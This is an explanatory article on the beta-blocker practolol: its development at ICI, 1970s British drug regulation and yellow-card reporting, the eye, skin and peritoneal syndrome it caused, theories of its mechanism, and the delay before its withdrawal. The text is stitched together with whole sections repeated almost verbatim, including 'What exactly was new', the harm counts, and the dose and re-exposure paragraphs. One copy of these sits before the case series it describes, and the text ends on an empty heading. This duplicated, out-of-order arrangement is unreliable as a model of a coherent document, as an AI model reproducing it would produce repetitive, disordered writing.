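# Practolol's oculomucocutaneous syndrome and harms that no test was designed to detect

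## What was practolol, and how were new drugs checked in 1970?

Practolol was a British heart drug. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) put it on sale in June 1970 under the trade name Eraldin, after the usual animal studies and patient trials and with clearance from the expert committee that vetted new medicines. Some people who took it developed a disease that no doctor had described before. It damaged the eyes, mucous membranes and skin, a combination doctors came to call oculomucocutaneous syndrome. In some patients it also scarred the lining of the abdomen. Sydney Tierney, an MP with affected constituents, told the House of Commons that, by one estimate, more than 250,000 people had each taken the drug for at least a year (Hansard, 1976).

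### Why doctors wanted a drug that acted mainly on the heart

Adrenaline makes the heart beat faster and harder by attaching to receptors, molecules on the surface of cells that set off a response inside. In 1948 the American pharmacologist Raymond Ahlquist sorted the receptors for adrenaline into two types, alpha and beta. James Black, a physiologist, brought that theory with him when he joined ICI in 1958, according to *Targeting the American Market for Medicines, ca. 1950s–1970s*, a history of the company's drug business. Black wanted to relieve angina, the chest pain that comes on when the heart muscle runs short of oxygen, by stopping adrenaline from acting on the heart. Drugs called beta-blockers can do this by occupying the beta receptors without setting off the response.

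It is fairly clear how beta-blockers help in angina. They make the heart beat more slowly and with less force, so it does less work and needs less oxygen, and the longer pause between beats gives it more time to fill. Multiplying the systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) by the heart rate gives a rough index of the load on the heart. *A review of beta-blockers and their use in general practice* (Davies, 1976) reported that practolol and three other beta-blockers each cut this product by about 20 per cent. For a patient with a pressure of 150 and a pulse of 80, that would be a fall from 12,000 to 9,600. Doctors also used beta-blockers for disturbed heart rhythms and for high blood pressure, although nobody was sure how the drugs lowered blood pressure.

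Beta receptors come in two subtypes. Beta-1 receptors are mainly in the heart, while beta-2 receptors are in the airways and peripheral blood vessels, among other places. A drug that blocks both slows the heart but also tightens the airways. Baker, Gardiner and colleagues (2017) explain in *Novel selective β1-adrenoceptor antagonists for concomitant cardiovascular and respiratory disease* that in someone with asthma, blocking beta-2 receptors can cause a life-threatening spasm and also weakens the emergency medicines that work by stimulating them. ICI's earlier beta-blocker, propranolol, was therefore a poor choice for a patient who had both angina and asthma or bronchitis.

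Practolol's selling point was that it acted mainly on the beta-1 receptors. Alfred Morris, the junior health minister who answered Tierney in 1976, called it an advance for this reason. But this selectivity only partly protected the airways, and Davies advised extreme caution with any of the heart-selective drugs in patients whose airways were narrowed. He also noted that practolol was rather weaker than its rivals against high blood pressure and, in some trials, against angina. So doctors who chose practolol often did so because it looked safer for that patient. The need for such a drug outlasted practolol, and Baker and colleagues were still trying to make a properly selective beta-blocker in 2017.

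### From the laboratory to the chemist's shop

Britain had no formal system for checking the safety of new medicines until after thalidomide, a sedative also given for morning sickness, which left an estimated 10,000 babies around the world with malformed limbs. Before then, ICI and other companies could market what they liked. In 1963 the government accepted a plan for an independent Committee on Safety of Drugs. The committee would judge whether a new drug's toxicity tests were adequate before patients received it in trials, judge whether the trials were adequate before general release, and collect reports of harm afterwards (Hansard, 1963). The scheme was voluntary, and two members of the group that proposed it dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme would not be enough.

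Manufacturers, not the committee, arranged the testing. A Lords debate in Hansard (1964) describes the usual steps. Chemists made the compound, and the company gave it to animals to learn what it did and at what dose it became poisonous. Human volunteers, often laboratory staff, took it next, partly to check whether people broke it down in the same way as animals. A small pilot trial in patients followed, then a full trial at a few centres, ideally with a matched group on a dummy treatment and with neither doctors nor patients knowing who had which. Lord Taylor, a doctor who opened the debate, reckoned that of every 4,000 new compounds, about 400 got through the animal stage and one proved really useful.

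*Red taping drugs* (1970), an admiring column in The Spectator that November, described the committee's routine. A company sent in its chemistry, its pharmacology and its toxicity results in animals and people. The committee decided first whether a limited trial could begin and later whether the company could sell the drug. The second decision took less than three months on average. If something in a submission looked unsatisfactory, a member of staff would ring the company's medical director. The column said the committee "hasn't made a single important boob since it was set up." Practolol had then been on sale for five months. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1971), the committee considered whether a drug worked only so far as that affected its safety.

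Historians have been more critical. In *Testing times*, Abraham and Davis (2006) compared Britain with the United States and found a "culture of reluctant regulation", in which officials knowingly let drugs of uncertain safety on to the market and trusted manufacturers' optimism about them. The column and the article agree more than they seem to, since informality that looks efficient before a disaster can look lax afterwards. But it isn't clear that a stricter committee would have stopped practolol by spending longer on the same file, since Morris told the Commons that the animal studies and trials had not predicted the reactions.

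The law changed soon after the launch, but this did not affect practolol. The *Medicines Act 1968* replaced the voluntary arrangement with compulsory licences from 1 September 1971. Products already on the market qualified for a "licence of right", which held the manufacturer to the specification and purposes stated in its application. Practolol received one automatically. The Committee on Safety of Medicines took over the old committee's work and had the same members.

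### What happened to a yellow card

Once a drug was on sale, the main national safeguard was the yellow card scheme. It began on 4 May 1964, when Sir Derrick Dunlop, the committee's first chairman, wrote to every doctor in the United Kingdom asking for prompt details of any untoward condition "which might be the result of drug treatment". According to *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (Metters and colleagues, 2004), reporting was voluntary and confidential, and ministers promised never to use the information to discipline anyone. A doctor had to suspect the drug but did not have to prove that it was to blame.

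Crooks (1977), in *The Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, followed the cards through the office. With the steps before the post box added, a report went like this:

1. A patient who was taking a drug fell ill and told a doctor about it. Patients could not send in cards themselves.
2. The doctor suspected the drug. If the doctor put the illness down to age, infection or bad luck, the process ended here and left no trace at the committee.
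3. The doctor filled in a reply-paid yellow card and posted it.
4. Medically qualified staff went through the new cards twice a week. Clerks coded the drug and the reaction and entered them on a computer.
5. For some reports a part-time field worker, also a doctor, contacted the sender to check the details.
6. The committee looked for patterns across the cards. It could question the manufacturer, warn the profession or recommend that ministers take the drug off the market.

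The third and later steps all depend on the second. The scheme worked well when doctors already had reason to consider drugs as a cause. For instance, it linked two medicines to jaundice, and the makers withdrew both. It had much less information about illnesses that nobody connected with medicines, and it was slow in the case of practolol.

Doctors often did not report even the reactions they suspected. According to Crombie (1975), the committee received 3,446 reports in 1968 from a population of 45 million, or about eight per 100,000 people, compared with 34 per 100,000 in general practices that kept special records for their Royal College. Crooks writes that the committee identified 53 women who had died of blood clots in 1966 and whose family doctors knew they were on the contraceptive pill. Those doctors had reported only two of the deaths.

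The cards also came without a denominator, the number of people exposed to the drug. Suppose that N patients take a drug and a fraction p of them suffer some harm. If doctors suspect the drug in a fraction s of those cases, and report a fraction r of their suspicions, the committee can expect

R = N × p × s × r

cards. It sees R. It may be able to guess N from sales, but it does not know s or r, so it cannot work back to the risk p. To take invented figures, let 10,000 patients use a drug that harms one in a hundred. That makes 100 injured people. If doctors suspect the drug in one case out of twenty and report one suspicion in five, a single card arrives. With a harm that nobody has heard of, s starts close to zero, and no amount of urging doctors to post their cards (which raises only r) will help much.

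### Events and suspected reactions

The way around this is to record adverse events without asking doctors whether they suspect the drug. Practolol prompted two Oxford epidemiologists, Skegg and Doll (1977), to argue for this in *The case for recording events in clinical trials*. They used the statistician David Finney's definition of an adverse event, a "particular untoward happening experienced by a patient". It might be a rash or a broken leg. A suspected adverse reaction is an adverse event that someone already believes the drug caused.

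If a heart patient on a new drug gets conjunctivitis, a common inflammation of the eye, that is immediately an adverse event. It becomes a suspected adverse reaction only if somebody blames the drug, and there is little reason to, because plenty of people get conjunctivitis. Skegg and Doll imagined this complaint in a trial of a drug for high blood pressure. In their example, the trial doctor measures the patient's blood pressure in several postures, runs a battery of tests for "predictable toxicity", and suggests seeing a family doctor about the eyes, so the trial's organisers never hear of the complaint.

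That battery consists of targeted tests, which are designed to detect a harm named in advance. They can work very well. ICI replaced its first beta-blocker, pronethalol, with propranolol after pronethalol turned out to cause tumours in mice, the kind of harm that animal cancer studies are designed to detect. But a cancer study is unlikely to show whether a drug is drying out patients' eyes.

In open event recording, doctors write down every adverse event, whether or not they suspect the drug caused it. A central office then looks for harms that no doctor may have suspected by comparing the rates of each event in people on the drug with the rates in people not on it, or in the same people at different times. Most of the events will have nothing to do with the treatment, but if one is clearly more common among the treated, that difference is a signal, a pattern that suggests an unknown harm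 and calls for investigation.

Skegg and Doll cited an example from a hospital monitoring programme run from Boston. Of 105 patients who received ethacrynic acid, a drug that makes the body shed water, into a vein, 26 per cent bled from the stomach or gut, against 4.5 per cent of other patients. None of the doctors in charge had blamed the drug. The large difference suggests that the drug caused bleeding but does not prove it, since patients who need such a drug by injection may well be sicker than the rest. Randomised trials largely avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the drug, but they include a few thousand patients at most and can show only the more common harms. Collecting and coding every event, including apparently unrelated ones such as broken legs, also takes a lot of work.

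### Three ways for a harm to escape

A harm can get past testing because nobody imagined it. Thalidomide is the usual example. *Living with Drugs*, a 1966 article in The Spectator, argued that no system of control available at the time would likely have kept it off the market, because nobody was then thinking of drugs as a cause of foetal abnormalities. Claims that nobody foresaw a harm are hard to prove, since one forgotten paper would refute them. The broader term "unanticipated harm" is therefore useful, because it covers any harm the tests did not target, whether or not anyone had foreseen it.

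In other cases people foresee a harm but don't test for it, because the test would be unethical, too slow or too expensive. After thalidomide, every doctor knew that a new drug might injure an embryo, but Lord Taylor told the House of Lords in 1964 that nobody could run trials on pregnant women. Crooks pointed out that trials may also leave out the very young and the elderly, who will take the drug once it is on sale, and that they can miss reactions with a long latency (the time between first exposure and the appearance of harm).

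A test designed to detect a harm can also miss it. According to Taylor, thalidomide given to pregnant dogs, cats, rats, mice or hamsters would have shown nothing wrong, and only rabbits reacted as humans did. A company that tested for foetal damage in rats would therefore have been falsely reassured. Taylor also told a story about a researcher who used animals to find a short-acting barbiturate, a type of sedative, and then gave it to a volunteer, a doctor who was still asleep two days later.

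If a test failed to detect a harm, researchers need a better test, perhaps in another species. If someone has foreseen a harm but nobody has studied it, somebody needs to fund the study or find an ethical way to do it. Neither remedy helps with a harm that nobody has thought of. The case for open event recording is strongest there, because it does not require anyone to name the harm first. However, someone must still decide whose events to record. A complete record of everything that happened to the women who took thalidomide would have missed the damage to their babies if it had covered only the women.

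Two of Søndergaard and colleagues' 12 patients noticed symptoms within a month of starting practolol. The other ten had been taking it for 10 to 26 months, with an average of 18, when their symptoms appeared. Symptoms did not take longer to appear in patients on 200 milligrams (one to 18 months) than in those on the higher dose (one to 26 months). This doesn't show that dose was irrelevant, since the researchers had no healthy practolol users for comparison.

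Patients also tended to stay on the drug after symptoms had begun. One patient with worsening psoriasis took it for another two years. When the Danish patients stopped, the rashes began to fade within days and had gone after three weeks. Of the three with long-standing psoriasis, two recovered shortly afterwards and the third improved considerably.

Five of the twelve then volunteered to take practolol again, and in all five the skin symptoms came back within half a day to three days. The symptoms had appeared on the drug, cleared without it and returned with it, which is about as strong as evidence from single patients gets that the drug was the cause. Most patients had taken over a year to react the first time, but took a few days at most the second time. Søndergaard and colleagues did not repeat the test in the two people with peeling skin, and they stopped offering it to anyone with eye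 symptoms once they realised that the eye damage might be permanent.

Re-exposure was therefore possible only for the part of the syndrome that healed. Doctors could not ethically use it to confirm that practolol had scarred a patient's eyes or abdomen.

Some patients fell ill only after they had stopped taking practolol. Gerard Vaughan, the health minister, accepted this in a written answer to Jack Ashley, an MP who campaigned for the victims (Hansard, 1979). It could happen in at least two ways. Scar tissue might already have been building up without symptoms when treatment ended, and only later have narrowed the bowel enough to block it. Or the drug might have started a process, perhaps an immune reaction, that continued without it. In either case, a doctor who asked only about current medicines would miss the connection.

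### What exactly was new

Hardly any of the individual signs were new. Dry eyes are common in older people and are sometimes part of an autoimmune disease. Psoriasis is common, and so are adhesions after surgery. Doctors also knew of Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a drug reaction that affects the eyes, mucous membranes and skin together. The skin blisters and peels, generally within weeks of starting a medicine.

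Practolol differed in its slow course and its combination of effects. Most of the Danish patients had taken it for most of a year or longer, and their main skin symptom was scaling. No known drug reaction combined a psoriasis-like rash with loss of tears and a scarred conjunctiva, let alone with a bowel encased in white tissue. The peritonitis came closest to being a new sign on its own, because it looked different from other peritoneal disease.

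But few patients had all the features of the syndrome. The pattern emerged across a group of people who took practolol, and a doctor with one such patient might see only part of it. If a rash cleared up when the patient stopped the drug, the doctor could suspect practolol. Dry eyes were much harder to attribute, because the tears often failed to return even when practolol was to blame. If a 70-year-old had dry eyes and no other symptoms, there might be no way to tell whether the drug had caused them.

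### How many people did it harm?

Nobody knows how many patients practolol harmed. According to the same answer in Hansard, the Committee on Safety of Medicines had received about 2,300 reports of suspected adverse reactions to the drug by May 1979, 36 of which referred to deaths. Hansard (1981) gives about 2,450 reports and 40 deaths by 1 February 1981.

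## What did practolol do to patients, and what caused it?

Many of the people practolol injured had common complaints, such as sore, dry eyes or an itchy, scaly rash. Some patients' symptoms cleared up when they stopped taking the drug, but others never made enough tears again, and a few lost most of their sight. Some needed surgery for a blocked bowel, which could develop even after they stopped taking practolol.

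### Eyes and skin

Wright (1975), in *Untoward effects associated with practolol administration*, described 27 patients with eye damage. They had keratoconjunctivitis sicca, in which a lack of tears inflames the surface of the eye. The conjunctiva, the thin membrane that lines the eyelids and covers the white of the eye, had also scarred and shrunk, and some of its cells had changed from one type into another (metaplasia).

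Dry eyes alone are uncomfortable, but artificial tears help. Scarring is more serious because scar tissue contracts, and a shrunken conjunctiva can stop the lids from moving freely and protecting the cornea, the clear front of the eye. Three of Wright's patients suffered profound visual loss. Most of the others kept good vision, and their symptoms eased once they stopped taking practolol, but most patients' tear flow did not fully recover.

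*Cutaneous and ocular reactions to practolol* (Felix, Ive and Dahl, 1974) described 21 patients with rashes, three of whom had lasting eye damage. Neither three in 21 nor Wright's three in 27 is the risk of taking the drug, since these doctors counted only people who were already ill. The two fractions are not really comparable with each other either, because everyone in Wright's series had eye disease to begin with, whereas Felix and colleagues started from people with rashes.

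A small Danish series by Søndergaard, Wadskov and colleagues (1976), *Aggravation of psoriasis and occurrence of psoriasiform cutaneous eruptions induced by practolol*, gives more detail about individual patients. They examined eight women and four men, aged between 43 and 72. Ten took practolol for angina and two for high blood pressure. Eleven had skin trouble, and six of those also complained of dry, painful eyes. The twelfth had eye disease but no rash.

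Five of the Danish patients developed a rash that looked like psoriasis, a common disease in which the skin forms red, scaly plaques. They had dry, coin-shaped patches on the trunk and the outer sides of the limbs, and thick, hardened skin on the palms and soles. Two others had exfoliating dermatitis, in which the skin reddens and peels over much of the body, and one had a widespread eruption of small bumps and blisters. The remaining three had had ordinary psoriasis for 20 years or more, and practolol made it worse and very hard to treat. For two of them, even raising the dose of methotrexate, a powerful drug for severe psoriasis, did not help.

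Practolol could cause a psoriasis-like rash in people who had never had psoriasis, and could also aggravate existing psoriasis. Under the microscope, the drug rash shared some features with early psoriasis. Søndergaard and colleagues thought a careful doctor could usually tell the two apart, partly because the drug rash disappeared so quickly when the patient stopped taking practolol.

### Ears, abdomen and chest

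Some of Wright's patients had ulcers in the nose and on other mucous membranes. Some had ear disease, either secretory otitis media, in which fluid collects behind the eardrum and muffles sound, or usually permanent damage to the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals. None of the twelve Danish patients had ear disease or the complication for which other patients saw surgeons.

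That complication was sclerosing peritonitis, a thickening and scarring of the peritoneum, the membrane that lines the abdomen and covers the bowel. Brown, Read and colleagues (1974), in *Sclerosing peritonitis, an unusual reaction to a β-adrenergic-blocking drug (practolol)*, reported it in three women who came to hospital with abdominal symptoms. All three had taken practolol. Surgeons operated and found massive adhesions, bands of scar tissue that stick organs together. Adhesions often form after an operation, but one of the women had never had abdominal surgery, and the adhesions looked unusual anyway. Brown and colleagues then learned of four similar cases through the Committee on Safety of Medicines.

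Peritoneal disease is rare except after surgery, so seven patients who had all taken practolol and developed the same unusual scarring are unlikely to be a coincidence. Seven cases of conjunctivitis in patients taking practolol would have been very weak evidence against the drug, because conjunctivitis is common.

Surgeons who treated nine patients from 1973 onwards found the small bowel wrapped in a dense white cocoon, which squeezed it and made it much shorter. The bowel had usually become blocked gradually, and many patients had lost a lot of weight. After the surgeons freed the bowel, it was slow to start working again, but the patients' symptoms eventually went away, and none had another blockage during follow-up.

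Doctors recognised the damage to the chest later. Wright had noted pleurisy, an inflammation of the membrane around the lungs (the pleura), in some patients. Then six people who had had surgery for the peritonitis became short of breath, with extensive scarring of the pleura and damage in the lungs themselves. *Interstitial pulmonary fibrosis* (Erwteman, Braat and van Aken, 1977) reported a case of scarring within the lung tissue as a new side effect. Pneumotox, a database of drug damage to the lungs and chest, lists a 1988 report by Lipworth and Oakley of a patient who needed surgery because practolol had thickened the sac around the heart until it constricted the heart.

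The worst harms all involved scarring of thin membranes (the conjunctiva, the peritoneum, the pleura and the sac around the heart). The rash is harder to explain because it healed. Either a single process had different results in different tissues, or practolol did more than one thing, and the case series are not enough to tell which.

### Dose, delay and recovery

Eight of the Danish patients took an average of 300 milligrams of practolol a day and four took 200. Two noticed symptoms within a month of starting, and the other ten after 10 to 26 months, or 18 on average. Symptoms did not clearly take longer to appear at the lower dose. They began after one to 18 months on 200 milligrams and after one to 26 months on 300. Søndergaard and colleagues had no healthy practolol users to compare these patients with, so the figures can't rule out an effect of dose.

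Patients also tended to stay on the drug after symptoms had begun. One, whose psoriasis had worsened, took it for another two years. When the Danish patients stopped, their rashes began to fade within days and were gone after three weeks. Of the three with long-standing psoriasis, two recovered shortly afterwards and the third improved considerably.

Five of the twelve then volunteered to take practolol again. In all five the skin symptoms came back within half a day to three days, although most patients had taken over a year to react the first time. This is about the strongest evidence that single patients can provide, because the symptoms came with the drug, went without it and returned with it. Søndergaard and colleagues did not repeat the test in the two people with peeling skin, and they stopped offering it to anyone with eye symptoms once they realised that the eye damage might be permanent,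 so re-exposure could confirm only the part of the syndrome that healed.

Some patients did not fall ill until after they had stopped taking practolol. Gerard Vaughan, the health minister, accepted this in a written answer to the MP Jack Ashley in Hansard (1979). This could happen in at least two ways. Scar tissue might have been building up without symptoms when treatment ended, and only later narrowed the bowel enough to block it. Or the drug might have started a process, perhaps an immune reaction, that continued without it. In either case, a doctor who asked only about current medicines would miss the connection.

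### What exactly was new

Hardly any of the individual signs were new. Dry eyes are common in older people and can be part of an autoimmune disease. Psoriasis and adhesions after surgery are also common. Doctors already knew of a drug reaction, Stevens–Johnson syndrome, that affects the eyes, mucous membranes and skin together. It makes the skin blister and peel, generally within weeks of starting a medicine.

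Practolol's syndrome differed from other drug reactions in its slow course and its combination of effects. The majority of the Danish patients had taken the drug for most of a year or longer, and their main skin change was scaling. No known drug reaction combined a psoriasis-like rash with loss of tears and a scarred conjunctiva, let alone with a bowel encased in white tissue. The peritonitis came closest to being a new sign by itself, because it looked different from other peritoneal disease.

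But many patients had only some of these effects. The syndrome was a pattern across people who took the same drug, and a doctor with one such patient might see only part of it. If a rash cleared up when the patient stopped taking practolol, that could point to the drug as the cause. Dry eyes were harder to trace to practolol, because the tears often failed to return even when the drug was to blame. If a 70-year-old patient had only dry eyes, the doctor might have no way of knowing whether practolol had caused them.

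### How many people did it harm?

Nobody knows how many patients practolol harmed. By May 1979, the Committee on Safety of Medicines had received about 2,300 reports of suspected adverse reactions to the drug, 36 of which referred to deaths, according to Vaughan's answer in Hansard. By 1 February 1981, the total had risen to about 2,450 reports, including 40 that referred to deaths (Hansard, 1981).

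These are counts of reports that doctors chose to send in, and Vaughan pointed out both times why they are not a tally of victims. Some of the patients would have fallen ill anyway, or had reacted to another drug they were taking. Other people had real reactions that nobody recognised or reported. The formula for the number of yellow cards, in which s is the share of cases that doctors suspect and r the share of suspicions that they report, therefore needs an extra term:

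R = N × p × s × r + C

where C stands for the reports of coincidental illness. The two errors pull in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Publicity makes matters more confusing. It raises s and r, which is welcome, but it also raises C, as doctors start to wonder about every heart patient with sore eyes.

The number of deaths practolol caused is also uncertain. Patients took it for heart disease, and some would have died in those years whatever they took, so a report of a death does not establish that practolol caused it. Some deaths from blocked bowels may never have been reported to the committee.

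Most of the suspected reactions occurred during or before 1974, when doctors first recognised a possible link. But about 150 more reports arrived between May 1979 and February 1981, years after general use of practolol had ended in most countries. Vaughan gave no breakdown of these reports, which might describe disease that appeared late or old cases only recently connected with the drug.

The number of people who took practolol is also uncertain. Sydney Tierney estimated that more than 250,000 people had each taken it for at least a year. David Owen, then a health minister, said in another answer in Hansard that sales amounted to around 250,000 patient-years of treatment. One patient-year is one person taking the drug for a year, or two people taking it for six months each. Owen's figure could therefore mean 125,000 people taking practolol for an average of two years, or 500,000 taking it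 for an average of six months. Tierney's estimate is consistent with Owen's figure only if almost everyone who took the drug took it for about a year, and it looks very much like the sales figure with "patient-years" misread as "patients". Owen would say only that "many thousands" had received the drug.

Based on those sales, the 2,450 reports amount to roughly one per hundred patient-years. The true rate of harm could be well above or below this reporting rate.

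### Compensation

ICI set up a compensation scheme in 1975 for people who could show that practolol had injured them permanently. Vaughan told the Commons in 1981 that the scheme had received over 2,600 claims by July 1980. About 1,300 claimants had accepted payment. ICI had rejected more than 1,000 claims because the medical evidence did not show permanent injury from practolol, and most of the rest were still under consideration.

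The 1,300 are probably the nearest thing to a list of confirmed cases, since claimants had to produce evidence of their injuries. But the scheme belonged to the drug's manufacturer, and people whose rashes had healed did not qualify. If every claim, including those outside the 1,300, came from a different British patient, then at least 150 claimants never appeared in a report to the committee, even though it wanted reports of temporary reactions as well as permanent ones.

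The scheme was voluntary, and the government kept out of it. When another MP, Roger Thomas, asked for an independent tribunal to re-examine claimants' records, Vaughan replied that he could do nothing to influence the arrangement (Hansard, 1981). He also did not want community health councils, which represented patients locally, to look for people who did not know why they were disabled, as he regarded that as a job for their doctors. Such schemes were very unusual, and his colleague Geoffrey Finsberg knew of only one other, for thalidomide (Hansard, 1982).

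### An immune reaction to an altered drug?

Any explanation of the syndrome has to account for several facts. Only some users fell ill. Most of them became ill after many months on the drug, but their rashes returned within days if they took it again. The damage appeared in particular tissues. Propranolol, which blocks the receptors that practolol blocks and others as well, did not cause the same disease.

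The long first delay and rapid relapse suggest an immune reaction, because the immune system can take time to become sensitive to a substance and then respond quickly when it meets it again. There were other hints. In 1973 doctors had reported a few practolol patients with an illness resembling lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. But practolol is a small molecule, and the immune system usually ignores small molecules. One theory got round this difficulty as follows:

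1. The liver converts some of the practolol into a chemically reactive metabolite (a breakdown product).
2. The metabolite attaches itself permanently to one of the body's own proteins.
3. The immune system treats the altered protein as foreign and makes antibodies against it.
4. The antibodies, or the immune cells that act with them, damage the eyes, skin and other tissues where they find the altered protein or something like it.

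Orton and Lowery reported in 1977 that metabolites of practolol bound irreversibly to hamster liver microsomes, fragments of liver cells that carry the enzymes for breaking down drugs. This made it chemically plausible that the drug could alter the body's proteins. But hamsters are a rather favourable case, because they metabolise practolol far more than most laboratory animals do. Unchanged practolol made up only 35 per cent of the drug-derived material in their urine, against 50 to 90 per cent in rats, mice, guinea pigs and rabbits. Humans are more like rats in this respect. They might still make a little of a dangerous metabolite, but experiments on hamster liver can't establish whether they do. And when researchers gave live hamsters chemicals that alter the activity of these enzymes, the amount of practolol material bound in the eyes did not change significantly.

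In 1978, Amos, Lake and Artis reported in the *British Medical Journal* that they had found antibodies that recognised a metabolite of practolol. If confirmed, this finding would have connected the parts of the theory. But others who tried to repeat the work found no measurable antibodies of this kind in any of the patients' serum they tested (the clear part of the blood, which contains antibodies). They tried again with the group that had developed the technique and still found none. They concluded that the original experiments must have used up or damaged the active serum.

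That may be right, but the same finding would be expected if the first result had been a mistake. The same researchers tried to provoke the antibodies by injecting rabbits and guinea pigs with metabolites bound to protein. The animals did not respond, but this is weak evidence because there was only about one metabolite molecule for every six protein molecules. Such experiments normally need at least ten metabolite molecules for each protein molecule.

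Amos, Brigden and McKerron had reported in 1975 that antibodies from patients bound to epithelium, the sheets of cells that cover the skin and line the mouth and eyelids, all of which the syndrome affected. This was some evidence of where antibodies might do damage, but an antibody can bind to a tissue without harming it. Damaged tissue can also provoke antibodies, so the binding might have been a result of the disease.

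### Did the patients with antibodies fall ill?

If autoantibodies (antibodies against the body's own tissues) caused the syndrome, the patients who had them should have been the ones who fell ill. Jachuck, Stephenson and colleagues (1977), in *Practolol-induced autoantibodies and their relation to oculo-cutaneous complications*, compared 51 patients on practolol with 204 heart patients who did not take it. Two kinds of autoantibody were significantly more common in the practolol group:

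| Autoantibody | Women on practolol | Women not on it | Men on practolol | Men not on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antinuclear factor, which attacks cell nuclei | 24% | 5% | 16% | 4% |
| Thyroid cytoplasmic antibody, which attacks the thyroid gland | 16% | 10% | 20% | 6% |

So practolol, or something that went with it, seems to have disturbed the immune system in many patients. (Patients were not randomly assigned to the drug, so the groups may have differed in other ways.) But only five of the 51 treated patients, about 10 per cent, had skin or eye complications, and four of those five had no antinuclear factor. Judging by the percentages, about ten treated patients had this antibody. Complications affected one of them and four of the 41 or so patients without it, about one in ten in each group.

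Jachuck and colleagues could not establish a link between antinuclear factor and the syndrome, but five cases are far too few to rule one out. Still, antinuclear factor was clearly not enough to cause the syndrome, and patients could develop the syndrome without it. Three of the five had an antibody against cells of the stomach lining, which was not associated with practolol. This might mean that people already prone to autoimmune disease were more at risk, or it might be chance.

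Four of the five were women, although the treated group was almost evenly split between the sexes. All three of Brown's first patients were also women, as were eight of the twelve Danes. Autoimmune diseases are generally more common in women, so this pattern fits the immune theory, but again the numbers are very small.

The skin tests in Denmark gave the theory little support. Søndergaard and colleagues applied practolol patches to the skin of ten patients, and none reacted. When they injected it into the skin, four reacted, but the reactions took more than 12 hours to appear and were not exactly at the injection site. These reactions did not look like either an immediate allergy or the usual delayed kind.

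### Was it practolol or beta-blockers in general?

Søndergaard and colleagues suspected that the drug's intended action, blocking beta receptors, was the cause. Skin cells also have these receptors, and blocking them might lower the level of cyclic AMP, a molecule that carries signals inside cells and is scarce in psoriasis. This would explain why practolol aggravated existing psoriasis. If so, other beta-blockers should do the same, and there were scattered reports that they did, including one from 1975 of a psoriasis-like rash with oxprenolol. Søndergaard and colleagues warned that propranolol might cause similar side effects.

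This explanation could well be correct for some of the rashes, but it is much less convincing for the whole syndrome. Blocking a receptor takes effect quickly, so it is hard to see why most patients took practolol for more than a year before symptoms appeared. Propranolol should have been at least as harmful, yet nobody found that it caused the same combination of scarred eyes, rash and cocooned bowel. Perhaps the best evidence against the explanation is that many patients who had reacted to practolol, and so were known to be susceptible, later took other beta-blockers without trouble.

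Antibody studies support the same conclusion. *Antinuclear antibodies in patients receiving non-practolol beta-blockers* (1978) reports antinuclear antibodies in 7.0 per cent of 767 people under treatment for high blood pressure, against 2.4 per cent of 2,470 healthy people. The excess was associated with methyldopa, an older blood-pressure medicine, and adding a beta-blocker other than practolol made no significant difference. Acebutolol may be an exception, since 23 per cent of a group of 29 patients developed antinuclear antibodies over a year. However, none of them developed the syndrome, and their tear production increased on average.

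Atenolol, which ICI sold as a successor to practolol, contains the same atoms and differs only in how a small group at one end of the molecule is attached to the ring. It blocks beta-1 receptors as practolol does, but the syndrome did not return over years of use. This suggests that the syndrome came from some detail of practolol's chemistry and had little to do with the heart-selective action for which doctors had prescribed the drug.

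Practolol is the only beta-blocker that produced the full syndrome. Doctors have linked several others to scarring behind the peritoneum, but it is doubtful whether the drugs cause it. The name oculomucocutaneous syndrome now also covers a reaction to eperisone, a muscle relaxant.

### What is still unexplained

Nobody has shown which molecule caused the syndrome. The researchers who could not find the antibodies to a metabolite came to think practolol itself was the more likely cause. They had grown human skin fibroblasts, the cells that make scar tissue, and found that practolol slowed their growth and their production of collagen, the main protein in scars, but its metabolites did not. However, propranolol and paracetamol also slowed the cells, and neither causes the syndrome. The effect also seems to be the opposite of what happened in patients, who had too much scar tissue.

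It is also unclear why some people reacted and most did not. Two of five Danish patients with the psoriasis-like rash had inherited tissue types associated with psoriasis, but the sample is too small to support any conclusion. Later research did explain why some patients have a dangerous allergic reaction to the HIV drug abacavir. The drug fits into one of the molecules that display protein fragments to the immune system, and changes which fragments that molecule displays. Something similar might have happened with practolol, but this is a guess. No animal has ever developed the syndrome, and doctors had long stopped giving patients the drug by the time researchers had the tools to look for an inherited susceptibility.

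## Why did it take four years to recognise the syndrome?

ICI launched practolol in June 1970, but most British doctors had no warning that it could damage the eyes and skin until July 1974. Chemists went on selling it for another year. The first delay happened because hardly anyone connected the drug with the disease. During the second, ICI and the Committee on Safety of Medicines knew of the connection and had to decide what to do about it.

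### From launch to withdrawal

Sydney Tierney read most of the dates below to the House of Commons in August 1976. Alfred Morris, who replied for the government, disputed none of them, according to Hansard.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1970 | ICI puts practolol on sale |
| 1972 | A published letter links the drug to exfoliative dermatitis |
| 1973 | Doctors report an illness resembling lupus in a few patients |
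| 8 June 1974 | The *British Medical Journal* publishes a letter about eye and skin disease in patients on practolol |
| 11 or 12 July 1974 | ICI sends its first warning to doctors and pharmacists |
| 9 October 1974 | ICI sends a second warning |
| 21 December 1974 | *The Lancet* publishes the first report of sclerosing peritonitis |
| January 1975 | The Committee on Safety of Medicines sends its own warning to all doctors |
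| 18 April 1975 | ICI sends a third warning, mainly about peritonitis |
| 30 July 1975 | ICI withdraws practolol from general sale |
| 1 October 1975 | By this date only hospitals may use it, and only for short periods |

*Skin reactions to practolol*, a letter published in June 1974, was the turning point. According to Tierney, the patients had both inflamed eyes and rashes, and seemed to have only practolol in common. ICI issued its first warning about five weeks later. It told doctors to stop the drug immediately in anyone with these conditions and asked them to report cases to both ICI and the committee.

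Someone who read both the 1972 and 1973 letters at the time could reasonably have concluded that practolol occasionally caused the same kinds of trouble as other medicines, though with hindsight the letters look like missed warnings. Many drugs can make the skin peel, and doctors already knew of several that could cause an illness like lupus. Nothing about either illness would have led a doctor to ask a heart patient about dry eyes.

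Accounts differ on when practolol left the market, probably because it was withdrawn in stages. *An instructive example of a long-latency adverse drug reaction* dates the withdrawal to December 1975. A minister told the Commons that the tablets were withdrawn in 1976 (Hansard, 1978), and Teeling Smith (1982), in *Adverse Reactions and the Community*, gives September 1976 for all oral forms.

### One report about eyes

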